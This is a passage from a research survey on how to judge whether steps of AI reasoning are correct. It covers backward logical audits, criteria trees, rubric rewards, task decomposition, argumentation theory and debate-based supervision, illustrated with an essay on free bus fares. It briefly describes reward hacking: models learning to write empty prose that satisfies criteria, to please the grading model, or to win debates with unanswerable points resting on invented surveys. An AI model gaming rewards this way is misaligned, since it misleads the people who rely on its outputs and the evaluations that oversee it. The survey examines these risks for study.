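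Here $\alpha$ is a choice of which earlier claims to keep, $C(\alpha)$ is the set of claims kept, and $\mathcal{E}$ is a model's estimate of the probability that those claims entail the new claim $C_k$. Suppose (1) has a 0.8 chance of being sound, and (2) follows with probability 0.9 if we keep (1) and 0.2 if we drop it. The score for (2) is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$.

This method works best on long artificial chains in which one error spoils many later steps. On these chains, You and colleagues report an F1 of 90.3%, 27.6 points above earlier methods. On *PRMBench*, their method scored 0.640 with GPT-4o-mini, while simply asking the same model to judge the whole chain scored 0.643.

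You and colleagues start their calculation from what they call base claims, such as the facts stated in a problem, and take the probability of each one as given. They say an external check should establish whether these claims are true. It is obvious which claims to start from in a word problem, but in an essay the writer supplies most of them.

### An audit that works backwards

In July 2026, Kohli and colleagues published an audit that uses no reference answer and no outside evidence. It works on a model's response as follows:

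1. Split the response into segments at punctuation marks. The question, or the description of a medical case, counts as segment 1.
2. For each later segment, list the sets of one or two earlier segments that might support it. For segment 10, there are nine single segments and 36 pairs.
3. Have a language model label the relation between each set and the segment, looking at nothing else. "Entailment" means that the set establishes the segment. "Implied" means that it gives weak but meaningful support, "neutral" that it gives too little, and "contradiction" that the two can't both be true.
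4. Discard the neutral relations and keep contradictions as evidence against a segment. Also discard an "implied" relation if even the nearest member of the set is three or more segments back, since weak support from far away is often just a shared topic.
5. Start from the segment to be judged and search backwards. At least one of its supporting sets must work, and for a set to work, every member must itself trace back to segment 1.

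Leaving contradictions aside, we can write the rule in step 5 as

$$G(S_j) = \bigvee_{P \to S_j}\ \bigwedge_{S_i \in P} G(S_i), \qquad G(S_1) = 1.$$

The large "or" covers the sets $P$ that support segment $S_j$, and the large "and" covers the members of a set. A segment is "supported" if the formula is true for it, "unsupported" if it has supporting sets but the formula is false, and an "orphan" if it has no supporting set. The final test counts both unsupported segments and orphans as failures.

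In one of the medical cases, a patient had testicular pain that went away, mildly enlarged veins in the scrotum, and a narrowed urethral opening. A model concluded that he needed no further imaging or surgical referral. The audit found three pairs of earlier segments that might support this conclusion, but each pair contained an orphan or an unsupported segment, so the conclusion failed. The physicians also rejected it, because the patient needed an ultrasound every year to track the size of the testis.

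The audit and the physicians also rejected the model's advice to reassure the patient and monitor him, but for different reasons. The advice may have been based on two claims, that the veins could cause an ache and that an emergency was unlikely. It failed the audit because the second claim was an orphan, though the physicians had marked that claim correct. The physicians were worried that the model had left out next steps the patient might need, such as an assessment of his urine stream, and searching the model's own text could not have revealed that omission.

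Elsewhere in the case, the audit labelled a segment about a "benign vascular or mechanical cause" as supported, though the physicians thought it too vague. It also labelled a recommendation to document the narrowed opening as an orphan, though the physicians considered it correct. Kohli and colleagues say their labels describe how coherent a response is, not whether it is true.

### Results on proofs and clinical cases

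Kohli and colleagues tested the audit on 100 mathematical traces from *Hard2Verify*, with 916 segments, and on 40 real cases in paediatric urology, with 305 segments. A senior and a junior physician labelled the clinical segments, marking 160 correct, 74 incorrect and 71 uncertain. The uncertain label covered hedged, vague and partly true statements. Kohli and colleagues counted these segments as wrong, reasoning that a partly true statement can mislead a doctor. They do not report how often the two physicians agreed.

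The main measure is balanced F1. If TPR is the share of good segments that a judge approves and TNR is the share of bad segments that it rejects, then

$$\text{balanced F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{TPR} \cdot \text{TNR}}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}}.$$

A judge that approves everything scores 0, since it rejects no bad segments. A judge that tosses a coin scores 0.5. The table compares models that judged the segments directly with models that only supplied the local labels for the audit:

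| Model | Mathematics, direct | Mathematics, audit | Clinical, direct | Clinical, audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.684 | 0.633 | 0.340 | 0.577 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.674 | 0.652 | 0.187 | 0.574 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.531 | 0.676 | 0.370 | 0.559 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.465 | 0.600 | 0.079 | 0.549 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.679 | not tested | 0.568 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.621 | not tested | 0.560 | not tested |
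| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.724 | not tested | 0.434 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.362 | not tested | 0.263 | not tested |

The audit raised Qwen3-30B's score on clinical cases from 0.079 to 0.549 and stopped it from approving nearly every segment, but barely made it more accurate. As a direct judge, it approved 96% of the good segments but rejected only 4% of the bad ones. With the audit, it approved 59% of the good segments and rejected 51% of the bad ones. These rates imply that it matched the physicians on 159 of the 305 segments when it judged directly and on 169 with the audit.

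The best clinical audit scored 0.577, practically the same as GPT-5.4-mini's 0.568 as a direct judge. The gap of 0.009 means nothing, because there were so few segments and the best of the four audits was picked after the results were known. The direct judges do better on other measures. The plain average of the two rates is 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.63 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.58 for the best audit.

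Whether the best audit or Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more useful depends on whether missed problems or false alarms do more harm. The audit flagged 169 clinical segments, of which 93 were bad. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged only 75, but 59 of them were bad. A hospital that wanted to miss as few problems as possible might prefer the audit, although 169 segments picked at random would include about 80 bad ones.

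The comparison may also be unfair to the direct judges, who could follow their instructions carefully and still seem far too lenient. They were instructed to reject steps that were clinically inappropriate, unsupported, contradicted by the case or logically inconsistent, but the instructions didn't cover vague or partly true statements. Such statements probably made up much of the uncertain group, which was almost half of the segments that counted as bad.

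In mathematics, DeepSeek V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini all did better as direct judges than the best audit, though GPT-5.4-mini's lead was tiny. The direct scores also seem to depend a good deal on the set-up. When Pandit and colleagues ran a version of Qwen3-30B on all of *Hard2Verify*, it scored 0.619, compared with 0.465 in this sample. If it had scored 0.619 here, the audit would have lowered its score slightly. GPT-5, which Kohli and colleagues didn't test, scored 0.858 on the whole benchmark.

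So the audit helps models that otherwise rarely reject anything, but there is little evidence yet that it improves on a good direct judge.

### Claims without an anchor and chains that break

In the audit's mathematics responses, between 26% and 32% of segments were orphans, depending on which model supplied the labels, and between 23% and 33% were unsupported. In the clinical cases, 38% to 46% were orphans and only 6% to 10% were unsupported. Kohli and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning tends to fail when a step relies on something that doesn't hold, while clinical reasoning tends to fail when it makes plausible-sounding claims with no stated basis.

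The contrast appeared with all four labelling models, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them. But it describes what the audit rejected, and a rejected step may still be correct. Doctors rely on a great deal of knowledge that no case description contains. A true statement about what enlarged veins can cause may have no support in the text because every urologist knows it, and the audit can't distinguish such a statement from a guess.

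The "implied" label may also cause trouble, because a labeller has to decide how much support is enough. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024) takes up Johnson and Blair's criteria and argues that the amount needed depends on the domain and the question. Kohli and colleagues used the same labelling instructions for mathematics and medicine, which makes the comparison cleaner, but the instructions may suit one field better than the other.

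The audit also doesn't account for the doubt that builds up along a chain of defeasible steps. A claim that rested on five "implied" relations in a row would still count as supported, whereas the averaging that You and colleagues use would lower its score as the chain grew.

### Why the free-bus passage fails

Suppose we audit the bus passage, with "Should the city abolish bus fares?" as segment 1 and no other context. A strict labeller would probably reach these results:

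| Sentence | Best support in the earlier text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Fares keep poor residents off the buses | none | orphan |
| (2) Free buses would carry more people | (1) | unsupported |
| (3) More people on buses means fewer cars | none | orphan |
| (4) Some say the money would do more if spent on extra buses | none | orphan |
| (5) An extra bus is no use to someone who cannot pay | (1) with (4) | unsupported |
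| (6) The city should abolish fares | (1) with (5) | unsupported |

Every sentence fails. Sentence (1) fails because a question about fares gives no reason to believe anything about poor residents, and (2), (5) and (6) fail because they depend on (1). But (1) is an ordinary way to begin an essay, and even an excellent essay would fail in the same way if it opened with a fact that wasn't in the question.

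Logic puzzles don't have this problem because they come with premises. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) also traces reasoning backwards, from a model's final answer through the steps it depends on, but the search ends at the puzzle's premises. A clinical case similarly supplies facts about the patient. An essay question supplies almost no premises, so finding good ones is part of the writer's job.

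We can judge support in essays without requiring everything to trace back to the question. *Assessing the Sufficiency of Arguments through Conclusion Generation* (2021) uses 1,029 arguments from 402 student essays, which Stab and Gurevych had labelled by whether the premises give enough evidence to accept or reject the claim. They found 66.2% of the arguments sufficient. This standard covers only the step from the premises to the claim, so (2) may well be correct given (1), whatever we think of (1).

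We could repair the audit in a similar way by accepting some sentences as starting points, perhaps because the writer cites a source or the intended readers already agree. Suppose we accept (1), (3) and (4). Then (2) follows from (1), and (5) gets some support from (1) and (4). If the labeller thinks that (1) and (5) make (6) a natural next step, (6) passes too. The whole passage now passes, although its reasoning hasn't changed. The writer still hasn't mentioned the cost of free buses or what the city should value. The audit also wouldn't reveal that the new passengers may not own cars, because the claim that there will be fewer cars is never written down and so is not a segment.

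Under the distance rule, answering an objection can stop earlier text from counting as support. Segment (3) is three segments before the conclusion, (6), so (2) and (3) together can't count as weak support for it. They are too far back only because the writer answers an objection in between. If she deleted (4) and (5), the case about traffic would come immediately before the conclusion and would count. Allowing longer distances would fix this example, but the limit is meant to exclude sentences that merely share a topic with the conclusion, and nearly every sentence in an essay on bus fares shares that topic.

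The links between claims can be useful even where these verdicts are not. For conversations, *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a system that records what each speaker has publicly committed to and which claims rest on which. If a speaker withdraws a premise, the system follows the links to every claim that depended on it. Suppose the speaker in a debate about fares concedes that (1) is wrong and that few residents avoid the buses because of the price. The links would show that (2) and (6) need rechecking, while (3) could stand.

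## Can a list of criteria stand in for correctness?

Sentence (5) of the bus passage, "But an extra bus is no use to someone who cannot pay," is relevant to the objection before it and fits an essay about poor residents. But it offers no evidence, and most readers will have heard the point before. A marker who can only write "correct" or "incorrect" cannot record most of these judgments.

A marker can score each step on several criteria, such as relevance, evidence, novelty and fit with the plan, instead of looking for a single property that makes it correct. This suits moves that aren't claims, because the marker can score a concession for fairness without asking whether it is true. But someone has to write the list, decide which criteria apply to which step, and say what to do when criteria conflict.

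### A tree of criteria

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic and Generalizable Process Reward Modeling*, have a language model write the list. Their system, DG-PRM, starts from pairs of steps in which one is known to be better:

1. GPT-4o reads each pair and explains why the better step is better. Each reason becomes a criterion.
2. GPT-4o rates the criteria good, ordinary or bad, and the system filters out the poor ones.
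3. Another model turns each criterion into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that criteria with similar meanings get similar numbers. A program merges those that are nearly the same.
4. A clustering algorithm groups the rest, and GPT-4o writes a broad criterion to sum up each group.

The result is a tree with broad criteria, such as logical consistency or clarity, above narrow ones, such as the correct use of formulae.

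To score a step, a model reads it along with up to 20 earlier steps and picks the broad criteria that apply. It does this five times, and the system keeps the criteria picked more than three times. If a broad criterion is too coarse, the model describes what needs a closer look, and a program finds the narrow criteria closest in meaning to that description. GPT-4o then scores the step from 1 to 10 on each criterion. A step gets about 3.7 criteria on average.

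In one example about a satellite in orbit, a step that balances gravity against the centripetal force gets 10 for its use of formulae and 9 for physical interpretation. A later step introduces the escape velocity formula, which is irrelevant to the problem, and gets 1 for its use of formulae.

The method still needs someone to say which step in each pair is better. For science questions, Yin and colleagues used reference answers. For open-ended requests, they built the tree from 5,000 examples of people's preferences between chatbot responses, so those criteria are GPT-4o's description of what chatbot users liked.

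### When neither step is better on everything

DG-PRM has no weights for its criteria. It compares alternative versions of a step by Pareto dominance, an idea from economics. If $s^{(i)}_l$ is the score of version $i$ on criterion $l$, then version $i$ dominates version $j$ when

$$s^{(i)}_l \geq s^{(j)}_l \text{ for every } l, \quad\text{and}\quad s^{(i)}_l > s^{(j)}_l \text{ for at least one } l.$$

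Suppose a model has written the objection that the money would do more if spent on extra buses, and we have three possible replies, with invented scores:

| Reply | Relevance | Evidence | Fit with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "But an extra bus is no use to someone who cannot pay." | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| B. "But the council's own report says that the extra buses it ran last year were half empty." | 8 | 7 | 5 |
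| C. "But extra buses are a bad idea." | 3 | 1 | 5 |

A fits the plan better than B, but B is more relevant and has better evidence, so neither dominates the other. Both dominate C. DG-PRM keeps the versions that nothing dominates and pairs them with versions they dominate, so the model learns to prefer both A and B to C but learns no preference between A and B. This seems right, because the choice between A and B depends on how much we care about evidence compared with fit with the essay's plan.

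A fourth reply, D, might be "Nobody should be too poor to take the bus." It scores 3 for relevance and 1 for evidence, because it ignores the objection, but 10 for fit. No other reply fits the plan as well, so nothing dominates D, and D dominates C. D therefore becomes an example of good writing because of one score. The method compares steps with one another, so it will produce a winner even when all the candidates are bad.

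Long lists also make dominance rare. If two steps are equally likely to be better on each of three unrelated criteria, one dominates the other a quarter of the time. With ten criteria, this happens in one of every 512 comparisons on average. Real criteria overlap, so dominance is usually more common than these figures suggest.

### What DG-PRM achieved

Yin and colleagues tested their system, DG-PRM, on *PRMBench*, the collection of mathematics problems with nine kinds of fault. DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.5 when asked to criticise solutions step by step, and 76.5 with DG-PRM. GPT-4o's score rose from 66.8 to 72.3, and a small 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 52.6 to 65.2.

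They also trained the small model on the preferred steps. To see whether Pareto dominance mattered, they compared it with pairing the highest-scoring version with randomly chosen others. Dominance improved results by 1.8 to 4.0 percentage points over random pairing on all four sets of science and common-sense questions.

The closest thing to a test on essays was MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended requests, ten of which are writing tasks. The small model's average score rose from 6.01 to 8.67 out of 10 on single-turn requests. However, GPT-4o wrote the criteria, scored the steps and graded the final responses, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce what GPT-4o scores highly. Three human assessors checked a sample of 100 sets of criteria and scores, and the median share they called good was close to 80%.

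DG-PRM also does not solve the boundary problem, since it starts a new step at each line break or at a label such as "Step 1".

### Rubrics for whole responses

A rubric can avoid step boundaries altogether if it applies to the whole response. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The reward for a response $\hat{y}$ to a question $x$ is

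$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j} w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall counts for 0.9. As Gunjal and colleagues point out, an answer key is a special case, a rubric with one item.

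One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 units for a full correction, but the reference answer is about 150, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential items (using the formula and recommending about 150), three important ones, an optional one and a pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. A response that uses the formula, takes in the patient's data and interprets the test result, but recommends all 780 units, could still get $1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 2.0$ points from a strict judge, for a reward of $2.0/5.3 \approx 0.38$.

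With a weighted list, a response can make up for failing one item by meeting others. That may be harmless in training, because better responses will score higher. But a standard of correctness doesn't allow it. In algebra, three clear lines don't make up for a false one. We could give a response no credit unless it meets every essential item, but then the essential items would define "correct", and we would have to decide what they are.

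The rubrics worked well as a reward. On HealthBench, a medical test graded with physicians' rubrics, a small model reached 23.9% when its training reward was a plain score from 1 to 10, and 35.9% when the judge saw a rubric before scoring. With rubrics written by people, it reached 34.8%. The test may favour this kind of training because it also uses rubrics, but the model also made a smaller gain on multiple-choice science questions.

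Rubrics can help even where there is an answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in mathematics that uses rubrics to penalise spurious steps, which a reward based only on the final answer would not detect.

### Rubrics for the stages of a research report

*RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) applies criteria to larger steps. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who defined the value of a prefix.) The model answers a research question in four stages, which it must label as it works: planning, searching for evidence, reviewing what it has found, and writing the report. The labels determine where each stage ends. The model can still revise its plan while searching, so it can do some of the backtracking that human writers do.

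A judge compares several attempts at the same question, writes criteria for each stage, and gives each stage a score $R_k$ between 0 and 1. The stage also gets credit for what comes after it:

$$G_k = R_k + \sum_{j>k} \lambda_{k,j} R_j$$

The number $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the weight of a later stage $j$'s score in the reward for stage $k$. Suppose every weight is 0.5. A plan that scores 0.3, followed by stages that score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, gets a reward of 1.55. A plan that scores 0.7, followed by three stages that score 0.4 each, gets 1.3. So the plan that did worse on the criteria for plans gets the larger reward. The reward for a step again depends on where the step leads, though this may be sensible, since a plan is meant to help with the report.

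The trained model averaged 55.5 on four tests of long answers, the highest of the open models compared. Adding stage scores and their credit for later stages raised the average compared with scoring only the final report. As with rewards for progress, this shows that the scores are useful in training but doesn't establish that they are accurate.

There is a more basic reason not to read these scores as verdicts. The judge drops criteria that no longer separate good attempts from bad ones. *ARBOR* (2026), a method for training models to search, has a similar rule, which tells the judge not to write a criterion for behaviour that both the good and the bad attempts share. In training this loses little, because a criterion that every attempt fails can't show which attempt to prefer. But if every draft of the bus essay invented a survey, the rule would remove the criterion against inventing surveys.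 (Li and colleagues do keep some permanent criteria for the final report, which might catch this.)

### Giving each step a job

The criteria for a step are easier to choose if we have decided in advance what the step is for. Reppert and colleagues design tasks this way, through a process they call iterated decomposition:

1. Break the task into a few smaller jobs that a language model can do.
2. Run the jobs on examples where people have already written the right answers.
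3. Compare the results with those answers.
4. Where a result is wrong, look at what went into and came out of each job to find the one that failed.
5. Improve that job, perhaps by breaking it up further, and repeat.

They applied this to questions about research papers, such as whether a medical trial used a placebo. One part of their program lists the trial's groups, describes each one, and checks whether any received a placebo and whether participants could tell which group they were in. Another part checks each paragraph separately for information about a placebo, and the program then combines the two results.

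In one trial, the placebo came in bottles labelled exactly like the drug's. But the model answered that participants could tell the groups apart, so the first part of the program returned "unclear". The second part found the placebo, and the final answer was right. The step about participants answered only one question, so anyone reading the record can see that its answer looks wrong, even without a general theory of what makes a step correct.

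Accuracy on examples set aside for testing rose on every task:

| Task | Starting system | Final system | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% | 48 |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| What experiments does the paper report? | 40% | 70% | 50 |
| What groups were in each trial? | 55% | 86% | 50 |
| How far did participants stick to the treatment? | 53% | 70% | 135 |
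| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% | 100 |

The first result is less impressive than it looks, because a simple keyword search got 94%, though it got only 10% on describing the placebo. Much of the improvement on the other tasks came from finding the right passages or showing the model examples of good answers. Models at the time could process only a few pages at once, so the gains might be much smaller with current models.

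Finding which job failed was probably the most useful part. On the question about sticking to the treatment, the starting system made 64 errors, and in 51 of them it wrongly claimed that the paper didn't mention something. In all 51, the program had picked a paragraph without the answer, so rewording the question to the model would not have helped.

Reppert and colleagues also offer a taxonomy, since people mean different things by "process supervision". They classify processes by how the steps are connected, what the steps do, who designed them, and whether they are meant to improve results, reflect ideal reasoning or make checking easier. They classify supervision by its goal, who does it, and whether the supervisor knows the right answer.

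To make sure that an answer depends on a model's written reasoning, a developer can pass that reasoning to a second model call that has no other information that would let it solve the task. If the second call succeeds, the reasoning must have contributed. The most important difference for essays is that Reppert and colleagues always had the right answer, whereas a supervisor of essays usually has to judge the process by "its own logic and consistency".

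### A decomposition for the essay on bus fares

Here is how one might divide up the essay:

| Job | What the model sees | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State what the city should aim for | the question | Does it say plainly that this is a choice, and name an alternative? |
| 2. Find evidence about who avoids the bus because of the fare | the question and a set of sources | Does the source exist, and does it say this? |
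| 3. Predict what free buses would do to passenger numbers and traffic | the evidence from job 2 | Does the prediction follow, and does it name the main exception? |
| 4. State the best objection | the aim and the prediction | Would someone who holds this view accept the wording? |
| 5. Reply to it | the objection, the aim and the evidence | Does the reply compare the two ways of spending the money? |
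| 6. Write the essay | the results of jobs 1 to 5 | Does every claim come from one of those results? |

These checks would catch several faults that were easy to miss in the finished passage. Job 3 involves considering new passengers who have no cars, sentence (5) would fail the check on job 5 as it stands, and an invented survey should fail the check on job 2 or job 6. Each check is still a criterion, but it applies to one job, so nobody has to pick it from a tree of criteria.

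Some of the difficulty remains. The check on job 1 shows the writer's values, but not whether they are right. We can hide sources from the model but can't remove what it learned in training, so it may write the reply from memory and ignore the evidence. We also couldn't improve the whole program as Reppert and colleagues did, because there is no right essay to compare its output with. We could improve job 2 that way if people had marked the relevant passages in a set of transport reports.

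### Empty prose and essays that break the list

A writer can satisfy many criteria without saying anything of substance. "While some would spend the money elsewhere, the evidence on all sides suggests that a balanced approach is needed" mentions an objection, refers to evidence and sounds fair. Training a model on such criteria would reward it for writing sentences like this. Concern about this kind of reward hacking led DeepSeek to avoid step rewards.

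One reply is to give the judge stricter instructions. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which scores research reports, instructs its judge that generic background should not score highly and that "surface-level coherence alone is not enough". Another is to make the criteria specific to the question. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information. A criterion such as "Compares the number of new passengers per pound from free fares and from extra buses" is hard to satisfy with empty prose.

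But a specific criterion can also reject a good essay. A writer who defends free buses because passengers board faster may have no reason to make that comparison. Making the criteria specific enough to exclude empty prose therefore makes good writing more likely to fail them. The problem is worst for unusual work. In *A Modest Proposal* (1729), Jonathan Swift attacks heartless attitudes to the Irish poor by pretending to recommend that they sell their children as food. The essay would do badly on any rubric that asked the writer to state a position sincerely.

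We could add an exception for satire, but we only know the list needs one because someone saw that Swift's essay was good even though it failed the criteria. The list records judgements that readers have already made, and it stays up to date only if readers keep making them. Those judgements are uncertain, since trained annotators agreed only moderately even on relevance and sufficiency.

### Who chooses the weights?

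The weights given to the criteria often decide the result. Reply B beats reply A by an average of 6.7 to 6 if the three criteria count equally, but A wins by 6.75 to 6.25 if fit with the plan counts double.

*ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), a test of how well AI systems carry out research projects, gives 40% of the marks in one part to analysing the results and 60% to writing the paper. A project that earned full marks for writing but only a quarter of the marks for analysis would get 70%, while one with the reverse would get 55%. Someone relying on the findings would surely prefer the project with the better analysis.

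Letting a model choose the weights doesn't help much. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) uses a scheme in which a judge model sets the weights of four qualities for each task: how comprehensive a report is, how deep it is, how well it follows the instructions and how readable it is. Setting the weights still involves a value judgement, but nobody has made it openly. None of the four descriptions mentions whether the report's claims are true, and leaving that out is a larger decision than setting any of the weights.

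Weights may matter less than these examples suggest. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional, their model's score on HealthBench rose from 37.2% to 38.8%, a difference they consider minimal. Perhaps most medical responses that do well on one criterion do well on the others. Weights matter when a response meets some criteria but fails others, as a well-written essay based on bad evidence does.

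The best defence of criteria is that people can inspect them. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), each criterion for a research report can be traced to the evidence behind it, so anyone who doubts the criterion can check that evidence. Yin and colleagues accept that their tree may contain criteria people wouldn't endorse, and they call for human supervision to refine it. Critics can correct a list of criteria in ways they can't correct a bare score of 6 out of 10. If writing counts for 60%, they can argue for 40%, and if a high-scoring essay cites an invented survey, they can add a criterion that the source must exist.

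## Can a step count as correct because it survives challenge?

When someone objects to a list of criteria, its author can defend it or change it. We could treat steps the same way and call a step correct if its defender can answer the relevant objections. Suppose someone challenges sentence (3) of the bus passage, "More people on buses means fewer cars," by asking how the new passengers travel now. If the writer can produce a genuine survey showing that most of them drive, (3) counts as correct. If she has no answer, it doesn't, at least for now.

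Philosophers call this a dialectical definition. It suits essays because the writer has to defend only the assumptions that somebody doubts, instead of listing every assumption in advance. But we need to say which objections are relevant, what counts as an answer, and when the exchange is over.

In formal logic, surviving challenge has an exact meaning. Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz described logic as a game in which a proponent defends a formula against an opponent. If the proponent asserts "P and Q", the opponent can demand a defence of either half. If the proponent asserts "P or Q", the proponent chooses which half to defend. A formula is valid if the proponent has a strategy that wins against every possible challenge. The rules of the game specify every possible challenge, but nobody has a complete list of possible objections to an essay on bus fares.

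### Critical questions

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, compiled partial lists. He described argumentation schemes, which are templates for common kinds of argument, and gave each one a set of critical questions. In the scheme for expert opinion, an expert in some subject says that a claim in that subject is true, so the claim is presumably true. Suppose the writer defends (3) by citing a professor of transport economics who says that free buses would take cars off the road. A challenger could ask:

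1. How credible is the professor as an expert?
2. Does the effect of fares on traffic fall within her field?
3. What exactly did she say? (She may only have said that it could happen in large cities.)
4. Is she trustworthy, or does a bus company pay her?
5. Do other experts agree with her?
6. What evidence does she have?

Most bad answers to the questions on the list would undercut the argument, and disagreement from other experts might also rebut it. The list helps a marker give a specific reason for rejecting the step.

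It is less clear whether asking a question is enough to defeat an argument. If it were, anyone could defeat any appeal to an expert by asking whether the expert is trustworthy. Walton and the computer scientist Thomas Gordon therefore proposed that the burden of proof should depend on the question. A challenger who doubts the professor's honesty, or says that other experts disagree, has to offer some evidence. But if a challenger simply asks about the professor's own evidence, the writer has to answer. So whether the step stands can depend on who has the burden of proof. The writer's answer is also a new step that somebody has to judge.

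### Rules for a critical discussion

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, at the University of Amsterdam, set out rules for the whole exchange. In their ideal discussion, two people discover that they disagree, settle who will defend what and which starting points they share, exchange arguments, and then decide the outcome. *Argumentation, Communication, and Fallacies* (1992) gives ten rules, and van Eemeren and Grootendorst count any violation as a fallacy. Several of the rules apply to problems in the bus passage:

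- People who advance a standpoint must defend it if asked. The writer can't answer doubts about (1) by saying that everyone knows it.
- Nobody may invent an unstated premise for the other side or disown one of their own. If the writer relies on the premise that nobody should be too poor to take the bus, she can't drop it when someone suggests free passes.
- Nobody may present a premise as agreed when it isn't, or deny one that both sides have accepted.
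- If a defence fails, the defender must withdraw the standpoint. If it succeeds, the challenger must withdraw the doubt.

These rules explain why a meeting of bus users can accept (1) as a starting point when a finance committee would not. But two people who share a false belief won't challenge it, so they can follow every rule and still reach a false conclusion.

Two of the other rules require an argument either to be logically valid or to use an appropriate scheme correctly. Applying them means examining the inference itself, as well as checking whether each objection got a reply. So even in this theory, surviving challenge is only part of what makes a step good.

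### The verdict depends on where the exchange stops

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a theory that ignores what arguments say and considers only which ones attack which. Here is an exchange based on the bus passage:

- A: Fares keep poor residents off the buses, so the city should abolish them.
- B: The money would do more if the city spent it on extra buses.
- C: An extra bus is no use to someone who cannot pay.
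- D: A free bus is no use to someone who lives where no bus runs.

Each argument after the first attacks the one before it. To find out which arguments stand, we can use the most cautious of Dung's methods:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers have all been rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

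If the exchange stops at C, we accept C because nothing attacks it, so we reject B and accept A. If someone adds D to attack C, we accept D, reject C, accept B and reject A.

| The exchange stops after | Arguments that stand | Does the case for abolishing fares stand? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | yes |
| B | B | no |
| C | A and C | yes |
| D | B and D | no |

In a chain like this, whoever speaks last wins. A is worded the same in every row, so labeling it "correct" means little unless we also know when the discussion ended. In algebra, by contrast, a valid line stays valid whatever anyone says later.

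In a real exchange, A can face several separate objections, and it has to survive all of them. If someone also objects that the city can't afford to abolish fares, and nobody replies, A is defeated no matter how the dispute about extra buses ends.

If two arguments attack each other, the cautious method accepts neither, as Pollock does with the conflicting reports about rain. Dung's more permissive methods let us accept either one, but not both. Trevor Bench-Capon added values to the theory. In his version, an attack fails if the audience cares more about the value behind the attacked argument than the value behind the attacking argument. An audience that puts helping the poor first might therefore accept A even if nobody can answer B.

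Dung's theory takes the attacks as given, but readers often disagree about whether one argument attacks another. A marker who thinks that C doesn't answer B would remove C's attack on B, and then A falls even if the exchange stops at C. We can use the theory to work out what follows from our judgements about replies, but not to make those judgements.

### How debate judges treat an unanswered point

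A competitive debate has to end, so its judges need a rule for points that nobody has answered. The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) publishes one. The rules described here come from a copy of its *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) that preserves an older edition, first compiled for the 2015 championship. WUDC overhauled the manual in 2021 and last updated it for 2026, so the current wording may differ.

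Debate judges are supposed to think like an "ordinary intelligent voter", who follows the news but has no specialist knowledge and no settled view on the motion. They credit any argument that isn't wildly implausible or contradictory, unless another team successfully rebuts it. If everyone ignores an argument, it is "still as true in the context of the debate" as when the speaker made it. Suppose one team argues that free buses would reduce car traffic, and the other side talks only about cost. A judge who suspects that the new passengers would otherwise walk should still give the argument some credit.

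Sometimes the other side has no chance to reply, for example because the last speaker explains something in a new way. The judge then has to estimate how well the argument would have stood up to a reply. The manual calls this robustness and treats assessing it as a last resort, because judges should normally rely on the teams' reasoning instead of their own.

The same approach applies to values. Judges shouldn't assume that the best policy is the one with the best consequences if the teams disagree about that. If all the teams share an assumption, judges should accept it. In a debate on fares, judges would therefore take the premise about what the city should value from what the teams argue or leave unchallenged. They can then reach a verdict on (6), that the city should abolish fares, without settling whether the premise is right.

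In schools debating, by contrast, a weak argument won't score highly even if nobody refutes it. *Rules of WSDC*, a set of notes for judges at the World Schools Debating Championships, tells judges to assess how strong an argument is whether or not the other team can refute it. So two judges who correctly follow different rules can treat the same unanswered step differently.

The universities' rule makes sense in a competition because it stops judges from finishing a team's work for it. It would be a risky source of training labels, because a model could earn credit by making more plausible points than its opponent has time to answer, and some of those points might rest on invented surveys.

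### Narrowing a dispute to one small step

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate to supervise AI systems. Two models argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which one wins. The researchers hoped the debaters could narrow a dispute that was too hard for the judge until only a small question remained.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a program, and another looks for flaws in it:

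1. The critic says that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author goes through the function line by line to show that the value is right.
3. The critic picks one line and says that the library it uses doesn't behave as the author claims.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the program runs on a different version of the library.

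The judge can now look up the version number, without having read the rest of the program.

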